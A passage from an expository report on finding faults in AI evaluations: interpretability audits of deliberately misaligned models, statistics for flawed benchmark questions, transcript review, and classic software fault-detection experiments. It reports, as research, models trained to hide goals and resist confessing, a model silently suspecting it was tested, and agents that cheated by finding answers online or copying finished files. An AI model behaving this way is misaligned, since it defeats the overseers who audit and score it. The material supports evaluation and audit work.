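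Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their activation-to-text tool in a similar way, on a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without the training data. Working without that data is a harder test than the one the three successful teams passed, because training data can describe the hidden goal directly.

### Whether built models are too easy

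An interpretability tool that works on a model built to test it may fail on a model trained in the ordinary way, because training on a narrow subject can leave unusually clear traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training. The difference in activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text was enough to reveal the subject. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed the traces, so researchers can do this to make the test harder.

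How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily an audit finds it. In *AuditBench*, models that learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples of the behaviour. Stronger training against confessing made the audits harder still. A success rate from models built one way may therefore not apply to models built another way, let alone to a model whose goal developed by accident.

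Failure on a built model should be more informative, because a tool that can't handle an easy case is unlikely to handle a hard one. Korznikov and colleagues make this argument about their artificial activations, which lack the correlations found in real models. But their test may be harder than a real model in another way, because it has one active pattern for every five dimensions, whereas their SAEs for a real model used about one active latent for every 14. Nobody knows how many patterns are active in a language model, so it is hard to say which case is easier.

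Built models are most useful for rejecting tools and comparing them on equal terms. They give less reason to trust a particular explanation of a natural model, which the tester has to check with a different kind of evidence.

### Checking written explanations of natural models

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* acknowledges this problem. Nobody knows what a set of activations represents, so the developers can't check a description directly. Instead, they count a description as good if a second copy of the model can use it to reconstruct the activations.

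The two programs being compared are far from independent, because they start as copies of the same model and train together. They could in principle develop a private code in which a phrase about the weather, for example, stands for something unrelated. The reconstruction would then be accurate even though the description was false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even interpretable.

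A tester could look for a private code by rewording a description without changing its meaning. If the second copy can no longer reconstruct the activations, it was probably relying on the wording.

Other evidence also suggests that the descriptions contain real information. In three Claude models, they became more informative during training, and they could reveal facts about a user, such as an occupation, that the conversation only implied. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they also indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported their case studies with other methods, including other interpretability tools and changes to the prompt. Changing the prompt is probably the more independent check, because two tools that read the same activations may make the same mistakes.

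Interpretability tools are becoming more important as a model's written reasoning becomes a less complete record of its thinking. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and now measures its progress by results on practical problems.

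Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. One is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only that reasoning may miss more. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents such as models attacking real computer systems, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

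An incident of this kind has no planted answer, so investigators can't score a tool's explanation of it as they could in an audit game.

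## Finding faults from the results: item statistics and transcript review

Most of the checks described so far need something extra, such as a second harness, an altered input or a planted case. A finished evaluation also contains evidence of its faults. The table of which models answered which questions correctly can point to bad questions, and the transcripts can show why an agent passed or failed.

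### Questions that strong models get wrong

People who rank models by average score assume that one number sums up a model's ability. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, work out what this implies for single questions. If the total score captures everything the results reveal about a model's ability, the chance that the model gets a question right is

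P = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

where a is the model's ability and d is the question's difficulty. This is the Rasch model, from the theory of educational testing. When a equals d the chance is 50%, and when a is greater by 1 it is 73%. A stronger model has a better chance on every question, so a question that strong models fail more often than weak ones is suspect.

One such question, from the arithmetic collection GSM8K, asks for the total price in dollars of 20 popsicles at 0.25 each and 4 ice cream bars at 0.50 each. The scorer accepted 7 but rejected 7.00, although the question itself gives prices to two decimal places. Suppose that the two strongest of five models write 7.00 and the others write 7:

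| Model | Total score | Mark on an ordinary question | Mark on the popsicle question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 50 | 0 | 1 |

Truong and colleagues use three statistics to find such questions. The item-total correlation measures how closely the marks on one question, x, follow the total scores, s:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

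where a bar means an average. For the popsicle question, x̄ is 0.6 and s̄ is 70. The top line is −12 − 6 + 0 − 4 − 8 = −30, and the bottom line is √(1.2 × 1,000), or 34.6, so r is −0.87. For the ordinary question it is +0.87.

The other two statistics compare questions with each other. The tetrachoric correlation of two questions is positive if models tend to get both right or both wrong. Truong and colleagues average it over all pairs that include a given question. Item scalability adds up a question's covariances with all other questions and compares the sum with the variation that chance would produce. If the Rasch model holds, a question should have a negative value on any of the three statistics only by chance.

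### Nine benchmarks

Truong and colleagues first tried the statistics on GSM8K, where an earlier project had labelled 88 of 997 questions invalid. All three statistics found the invalid questions faster than simpler methods, such as ranking questions by how much the models' results varied. Each statistic missed some invalid questions that another flagged.

They then used the tetrachoric correlation to pick the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, and people reviewed them:

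| Benchmark | Models | Questions | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90 | 997 | Psychologist specializing in mathematics assessment |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 79 | 271 | The same psychologist |
| MedQA (medical board exams) | 91 | 998 | Two licensed medical professionals |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 79 | 252 | The same two professionals |
| MMLU professional medicine | 79 | 261 | The same two professionals |
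| MMLU, five other subjects | 79 | 565 | Checked against public sources |
| OpenBookQA (common sense) | 91 | 500 | Checked against public sources |
| ThaiExam | 40 | 560 | Native Thai speaker |
| AIR-Bench (safety) | 41 | 5,693 | One of the benchmark's creators |

In the most successful case, 84% of the flagged questions (42 of 50) had a real flaw. The flaws were in the wording, the answer key or the scoring code. On GSM8K, the psychologist found 16 invalid questions that the earlier project had missed. The GSM8K scorer took the last number in a reply as the answer and didn't treat 15.0 as equal to 15.

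AIR-Bench tests whether models respond safely to harmful requests. One prompt is a request, in heavy dialect, for a scheming character who is a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". "Bird" here means a woman, but models that wrote about actual birds scored higher than models that interpreted the word correctly. On another prompt, the scorer passed any reply that mentioned consulting a professional, whatever else it contained.

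The method works better with more models and more developers. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. A laboratory with a new safety test may have run it on only a handful of its own models, which are too few and too similar for this method.

### What the statistics miss

These statistics don't reveal a fault that lowers every model's score equally. If a harness fails to credit a random tenth of all right answers, strong models still beat weak ones on nearly every question. If it rejects every reply to one question, the marks don't vary, so the correlation is undefined. A team can list such questions separately but can't tell from the table whether they are broken or just too hard.

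A wrong answer key is easy to spot if the strong models are right and all the weak ones share the key's mistake, because the correlation is then strongly negative. It is harder to spot if only the best model is right, so a model well ahead of the rest can lose marks for correct answers without the statistics showing a problem. Suppose that, among the same five models, A gives the true answer, B and C share the key's mistake, and D and E choose something else. The marks are 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and the correlation is +0.29, so the question looks sound. If A also shares the mistake, the correlation is even higher.

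The statistics can also flag a valid question if the benchmark measures more than one ability, so a flag is only a reason to read the question. On a hacking test, for instance, the most capable models might refuse one alarmingly worded task more often than weaker models. The task would then have a negative correlation even if its scorer worked perfectly.

### Reviewing the tasks that models fail

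Auditors with only a few models can start from the tasks those models keep failing. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. It had selected them in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three engineers. OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve 138 of the 500 in 64 runs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least six engineers independently reviewed each of the 138, and that another team rechecked any problem they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

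In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three bugs. The other 7 tasks had miscellaneous problems.

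Tasks that no one should be able to solve can act as a negative control. When GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, OpenAI suspected that the model had seen the solutions in training. One of these tasks required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model recalled in its reasoning which release of the software had introduced it.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that were hard for o3. If the other 362 had no flaws, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. But some of them may well have the opposite flaw, tests that accept bad solutions, because that makes a task easy to pass and would have kept it out of the 138.

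OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before they saw the filter's analysis, and judged 249 to be broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that accept incomplete solutions, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

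The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 249 tasks are broken, only 65.9% are sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 105 broken ones. It could have passed them because the tests were too lenient, or because it guessed or remembered what the tests required.

### Solutions that pass but shouldn't

Auditors must examine tasks that models pass, or read the tests themselves, to find tests that are too lenient. An independent audit of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 took the second approach. The auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and asked it to rate the tests' coverage from 1 to 5. The benchmark's developers had already spent an average of three hours reviewing each task and had used an agent to look for ways to cheat.

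Claude gave 15 tasks a rating of 3 or lower. The auditor checked these by hand and judged that two were false alarms and ten had real problems, but lacked the expertise to judge the other three. By this one person's judgment, the false-alarm rate was between 13% and 33%. In one task, an agent had to recover lost changes to a website and merge them, but it could pass by copying the finished files from another folder. In another, the reference solution broke the instructions but still passed the tests, so running it as a positive control would not have revealed the problem.

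In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked how often code that passes the tests would satisfy the people who maintain the software. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted, without being told whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches.

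METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68% baseline, so a model would score 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. On this scale, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. METR's error ranges don't account for uncertainty in the baseline. Because the baseline comes from only 47 patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 81%, which would put the score in the example anywhere from 63% to 42%.

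Only some of the rejections are evidence of faults in the tests. Maintainers rejected some patches for not fixing the bug or for breaking other code, and the tests should have caught those. They rejected others for poor style, which the tests weren't meant to measure. Unlike human programmers, the agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

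METR's figures appear to conflict with OpenAI's on whether the tests reject good solutions. METR's maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and found one worth accepting for only one task. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. The two groups also judged different things. OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests *could* reject a correct solution, on tasks chosen because a model kept failing them, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular failed patch was good enough to use.

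### Searching transcripts with a language model

A transcript records an agent's messages, commands and errors, and can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Reviewers therefore use language models to search transcripts for particular events, then check the matches by hand.

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks. They examined 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks with Docent, a transcript search tool from the research organization Transluce. They used GPT-5 to search for violated instructions, failed tool use, corrected mistakes, attempts to verify an answer, obstacles in the environment, and cheating.

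The search exposed a fault in an official agent for tau-bench, the customer service benchmark. Some of the worked examples in the agent's prompt were real questions from the test. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent and had to discard them. In another benchmark, AssistantBench, the search found eight cases where an agent had come across the benchmark's answers online.

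It also found many obstacles unrelated to the agents' ability, such as crashed browsers and missing software. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research, these appeared in 40% of failed attempts and 11% of successful ones. Removing them wouldn't necessarily have turned those failures into successes, because the agent might have made another mistake later. On AssistantBench the figures were 56% and 2%, but the reviewer counted an obstacle there only if the agent had never submitted a final answer, so obstacles in successful attempts could rarely be counted.

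Kapoor and colleagues checked some of the flags by hand:

| Benchmark | What the reviewer looked for | Flags checked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Broken instructions | 49 | 13% |
| tau-bench | Broken instructions | 36 | 6% |
| CORE-Bench | Attempts to verify an answer | 31 | 0% |

None of these figures covers the searches for obstacles or cheating, which are the most useful for finding faults in an evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues also didn't measure how many events the reviewer missed, because that would have required reading long transcripts it hadn't flagged. On one search, Claude Sonnet 4 mostly agreed with GPT-5, but judge models tend to share errors, so their agreement is only limited evidence of accuracy.

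A team can estimate how many cases a transcript search missed by reading a sample of the transcripts it didn't flag. Suppose a search of 1,000 transcripts flags 100, of which 90 prove correct. The team then reads 100 of the 900 unflagged transcripts and finds 5 that should have been flagged. That suggests the search missed about 45 cases and found 90 of about 135, or two thirds. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend checking unflagged transcripts for this reason.

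Their guide uses Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that runs such searches, and works through an example on Cybench, the set of hacking tasks. Scores were lower than expected, and when the researchers read some transcripts, they found the model had sometimes refused to continue. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways. The researchers then had a language model sort whole transcripts into four groups, from earnest attempts to persistent refusals. At first the classifying model sometimes continued the hacking task instead of classifying the transcript, so they made the instructions clearer.

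The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a similar system to look for cheating. Three models each rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and the system reports a case if the average is at least 5 (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, because people can discard false alarms but never see the cases a reviewer misses. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable on hacking tasks, where they had mistaken legitimate methods for shortcuts.

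Transcripts can also explain why two laboratories' results differ. CAISI read other evaluators' published transcripts and discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while they had not. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify whether to allow access.

### People as the oracle

All these methods end with a person deciding whether something is really wrong, which takes a lot of work. The original selection of SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 individual reviews, and at least 82 flawed tasks still got through. Rechecking 138 tasks took at least 828 more reviews. Specialized subjects also need specialist reviewers, as the three unresolved Terminal-Bench tasks and the Thai exam show.

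Experts also disagree. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once accepted. Some of these rejections may have occurred because the code was old and the maintainers couldn't run their usual automatic tests. But they rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably over minor details. A yes-or-no verdict turns small disagreements into opposite answers. Dubois and colleagues advise using several raters for judgments such as whether a reply is harmful, and measuring how far they agree.

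People's expectations affect which results they check. The Cybench investigation began with a disappointing score, and OpenAI's first audit began with tasks its model had failed. Suppose a team runs 100 tests of dangerous abilities, and faults lower ten scores and raise another ten by 20 points each. These faults cancel out in the average. If the team investigates only the alarmingly high scores, it corrects those ten and leaves the ten low ones, which makes the average 2 points too low.

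Expectations can also affect a rater's verdict. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend that raters not see the software's verdict or know which result the researchers hope for. METR hid who had written each patch, although a maintainer might have recognized an old one.

To avoid selecting transcripts because their results are surprising, a team can decide before the run how many to read and draw them at random from both passes and failures.

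## Experiments that compare kinds of check

Self checks or another careful reading of the code may find faults that comparing two harnesses misses. Testing this requires applying several kinds of check to the same faulty programs and recording which faults each one finds. Few people have done this, and one of the most detailed attempts reused programs from the 1986 anti-missile experiment.

### Self checks against voting

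Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall (1990), in *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, gave eight of those programs to 24 programmers, three per program. Each programmer first wrote self checks from the specification alone, then read the program and added more. Leveson et al. treat the checks and the code reading needed to write them as one method, which they call instrumentation.

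The 1986 experiment had already tested these programs rigorously by comparing the outputs of 28 versions on a million inputs. Instrumentation still exposed six faults that this comparison had missed.

Leveson and colleagues then ran the programs on 100,000 new inputs and compared instrumentation with voting, which detects a fault when versions disagree:

| Detected by | Faults |
|---|---|
| Voting only | 8 |
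| Instrumentation only | 8 |
| Both | 10 |

Each method found 18 of the 26 faults, so a team that used only one would have missed nearly a third of them. There were probably others that neither method found. Ten faults turned up in both sets, so a capture-recapture estimate that treats the methods like two reviewers gives a total of 18 × 18 / 10, or about 32, which leaves about six undiscovered. This estimate is rough, and it would be too high if the methods tend to find different faults.

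Voting looks better if we count failures instead of faults. When at least one version in a pair was wrong, the two outputs differed 3,529 times and were identically wrong only 112 times, so comparing them revealed about 97% of these failures. But the average coverage per fault was only 84%. The two figures can differ because a few faults cause most of the failures. Suppose one fault causes 950 failures, of which a comparison reveals 98%, and another causes 50, of which it reveals 70%. The comparison then reveals 966 of 1,000 failures, or about 97%, but the average for the two faults is 84%. The lower figure is more relevant to someone repairing a harness, because a fault that rarely causes failures on today's model may cause them often on the next.

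The gold program, which served as the oracle in 1986, turned out to have two faults of its own. On every input in that experiment, at least 19 of the 27 versions agreed with it. So either its faults never affected its output during the million runs, or whenever they did, most of the other programs gave the same wrong output. In either case, comparing it with a few more versions would probably not have revealed the faults.

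### A fault in calculating the area of a triangle

One of the anti-missile conditions asks whether three radar points form a triangle whose area is greater than a given threshold. A program can calculate the area from the lengths of the sides, a, b and c, using Heron's formula:

area = √(s(s − a)(s − b)(s − c)), where s = (a + b + c) / 2

The formula is correct, but computing it is unreliable when the points are almost in line. The longest side is then nearly as long as the other two combined, so one of the differences is close to zero and rounding can change it by a large proportion. Leveson and colleagues describe a fault of this kind.

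For example, the points (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 4) lie on a straight line, so the area is zero. Rounded to three digits, the distances between them are 2.24, 2.24 and 4.47. Then s is 4.475, s minus the longest distance is 0.005, and the formula gives an area of about 0.33.

If the threshold is 1, the program still gives the right answer, because 0.33 and 0 are both below it. Comparing this answer with another program's therefore doesn't reveal the fault. The fault changes the output only if the threshold is below 0.33. Real programs keep many more digits, so the error is far smaller, and a random input will hardly ever combine three points in a line with a threshold low enough for the error to change the output.

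A self check can detect the error without such an input by calculating the area a second way, directly from the coordinates, and comparing the two results. When one corner is at (0, 0), the area is half the absolute value of x₂y₃ − x₃y₂. Here the area is |1 × 4 − 2 × 2| / 2 = 0, and the check reports an error of 0.33 whatever the threshold is.

A simpler check, that none of the three differences is negative, would miss the example above but catch the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Their rounded distances are 1.41, 1.41 and 2.83, so s is 2.825. This is less than the longest side, so the program has to take the square root of a negative number.

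Voting could check the areas too, but only if every version calculated one. A version that decides the question another way has no area to compare. Leveson and colleagues point out that if all versions had to have identical internal states, there would be no reason to write more than one.

*A Library of Failure Regions* (Shimeall, 1991) gives three conditions for a fault to change a program's result. The input must make the program execute the faulty code, the faulty code must produce a wrong internal value, and the wrong value must affect the result. Comparing final outputs can detect the fault only when all three conditions hold, but a well-placed self check needs only the first two. Suppose a program executes some faulty code on 10% of inputs, the code produces a wrong value 1% of the time, and 1% of those wrong values affect the result. On 100,000 inputs, a self check would have about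 100 chances to catch the fault, and a comparison of outputs would have about one. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the self check would have about one chance, and the comparison would most likely have none.

### What made a self check effective

The programmers differed greatly in their ability to write useful checks. Of the 34 checks that detected a real fault, only four came from the specification alone, and the other 30 came from programmers who had read the code. A programmer with only the specification knows that the program must decide whether an area exceeds a threshold, but not that it uses Heron's formula, and so has no reason to test points that lie in a line.

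Programmers found 43% of the detected faults by reading the code, without the self checks. A team that commissioned self checks but told the programmers not to study the code would lose much of the benefit.

The advice to keep the writer of a second harness away from the first one still applies. A second implementation is useful only when it disagrees with the original, so its writer should avoid absorbing the original's assumptions, whereas someone writing a self check needs to know those assumptions in order to question them. One programmer in the experiment tried to combine the two approaches by writing a new version of the program to compare with the existing one. The new version was meant to be different but caught only 13 of 80 failures. Studying the original may have led the programmer to repeat its mistakes, although one case can't establish that.

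Some checks could have detected a fault but were in the wrong place. A harness can have the same problem if it gives every missing question a mark of zero before checking that it has 1,000 marks, because the check will then always pass.

The checks also produced many false alarms, and some introduced new faults into the programs. Some false alarms are hard to avoid in numerical code, because a check that calculates an area in two ways needs a tolerance when comparing the results, which makes it subject to the consistent comparison problem.

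*Dynamic assertion testing of flight control software* reports from an older experiment that assertions would detect 87% of the typical errors that the experimenters introduced into a program. This is more favourable than the 1990 results but doesn't contradict them, because introduced errors may be easier to detect than faults that have survived a million test runs. The experiment also showed that far fewer assertions could be enough, because the best ones indirectly tested other values too. Similarly, in a harness, checking that every question loaded at the start has exactly one mark at the end tests the loading, the calls to the model and the scoring together.

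### Five techniques on a combat simulation

Shimeall and Leveson (1991), in *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination*, widened the comparison to five techniques. They used eight versions of a different program, a combat simulation called CONFLICT. The techniques included voting, self checks, and testing, with some test cases based on the specification and others on the structure of the code.

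The fourth technique was code reading by stepwise abstraction. The reader works out what each small piece of code does, combines these descriptions until they cover the whole program, and compares the result with the specification. The code had no comments, so readers couldn't rely on what its author believed it did. The last technique, static data-flow analysis, searches a program without running it for suspicious patterns, such as a variable used before it has a value.

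*An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, a thesis from the University of California, Irvine, reports that most of the faults were each detected by only one technique. If five techniques worked independently and each found half of the faults, only about 16% of the detected faults would be found by a single technique. For that share to reach 50%, each technique would have to find no more than about 26% of the faults. So either most of the techniques missed a large majority of the faults, or they were good at finding different ones.

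The faults suggest why different kinds of check might catch different errors. Shimeall's list for the first version of CONFLICT includes one that can leave a battalion with a negative number of weapons. A self check could catch that at once. A comparison of final results would reveal it only if neither of the two opposing battalions carries out a new command before the simulation ends. Another fault makes the program ignore priority when commands fall due together and carry them out in list order. This produces no impossible value, so a self check on the range of each number would miss it, but a reader with the specification might notice. A third crashes the program when a squadron leaves the map, so any test that sends one off the map would expose it.

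Six of the first thirteen faults on the list are input checks that are too strict. One rejects storms that move in a negative direction, which the specification allows. Rejecting bad input is normally good practice, but overly strict checks were the largest single source of faults here. A test with a negative speed would reveal this fault, as would comparison with a version that accepts negative speeds.

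The thesis is particularly critical of replacing testing with voting, because voting among untested programs may not raise the chance of a correct result enough for systems where reliability matters. The equivalent in a harness would be to generate three untested scorers and accept the majority's scores.

Testing may not remove the faults that matter most to voting, though. Knight and Leveson, citing an earlier report of the CONFLICT study, say that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made several versions fail together. By contrast, *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that proper testing would easily have caught most of the shared faults in its twenty programs. Seven of the 61 distinct faults were shared, some very widely, with one affecting as many as 14 programs. Most of the seven were trivial, but the two difficult ones both came from ambiguities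 in the specification, which would also make it hard for a tester to know what result to expect.

Code inspection can find faults that extensive testing has missed. In the UCLA flight control experiment, according to the account Knight and Leveson quote, tests after acceptance found five faults, two of which were identical. Code inspection found six more, all different from one another.

### Why averages for single techniques mislead

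Most research on detecting faults measures one technique at a time. *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) reviewed 68 papers and found that test techniques detected about 50% of defects on average, with a range of 7% to 89%. Specification-based tests averaged 53% and code-based tests 55%, so neither had a clear advantage.

These averages don't tell a team how much it will gain by using both. Wagner notes that analyses often ignore the dependence between techniques, even though it has a huge influence on their value. The gain depends on whether both techniques have trouble with the same cases, as in Littlewood and Miller's model of programs written by different methods. Suppose each technique finds half of the faults. If both always find the same half, the second adds nothing and 50% escape. If the second is equally likely to find any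 fault, 25% escape, and if it finds exactly the half that the first misses, none escape. A technique with a poor average can therefore be the better addition if it finds faults that the team's existing checks miss.

### From Pascal programs to evaluation harnesses

No published study appears to have run several of these checks on the same set of known faults in an evaluation harness. The nearest evidence comes from the planted faults in GameEngineBench, the statistics that Truong and colleagues used to find invalid questions, and the metamorphic tests of language models. In each case, one check found faults that another missed.

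The exact numbers from 1990 are unlikely to apply to harnesses, partly because the yes-or-no outputs of the students' short programs hid many internal errors. The share of faults found by voting and by instrumentation also depends on the number of inputs. With ten million inputs, voting might have found several of the faults that only instrumentation detected. A benchmark usually has a few hundred or a few thousand questions, so comparing harnesses will probably miss more of the rare faults than voting did in the experiment. Self checks would also have fewer chances to detect faults, but code reading would be unaffected because it doesn't depend on inputs.

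Many harnesses build a prompt, store a reply and extract an answer, so testers can often compare these intermediate values across two harnesses even if the rest of the code differs, an advantage the anti-missile programs lacked. Such comparisons should detect some faults that would otherwise need a self check.

The effect of coding agents is harder to predict. An agent can read a harness and write hundreds of self checks with little effort, but the 1990 experiment suggests that most of them may never detect anything and that some will be wrong. Konstantinou and colleagues also found that models wrote weaker tests after seeing faulty code, whereas the students wrote nearly all of their effective checks after reading the code. The tasks differed, since the students were adding checks to a program and the models were testing code from their own earlier attempt. Nobody has tested whether an agent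 told to look for faults in someone else's harness would do as well as the students.

A proper comparison could draw on the issue trackers of open-source harnesses, which record hundreds of scoring faults, often with the code before and after the repair. Researchers could restore a sample of these faults, give the harnesses to people or agents who don't know what is wrong, and assign each group one kind of check. They would need to record the hours spent and the false alarms as well as the faults found, because code reading and a second implementation take very different amounts of work. The sample would favour checks that resemble what users do, since it would contain only faults that somebody had already noticed. Researchers could therefore also plant faults that never change the final score on the test questions, and measure how many of these each check detects.
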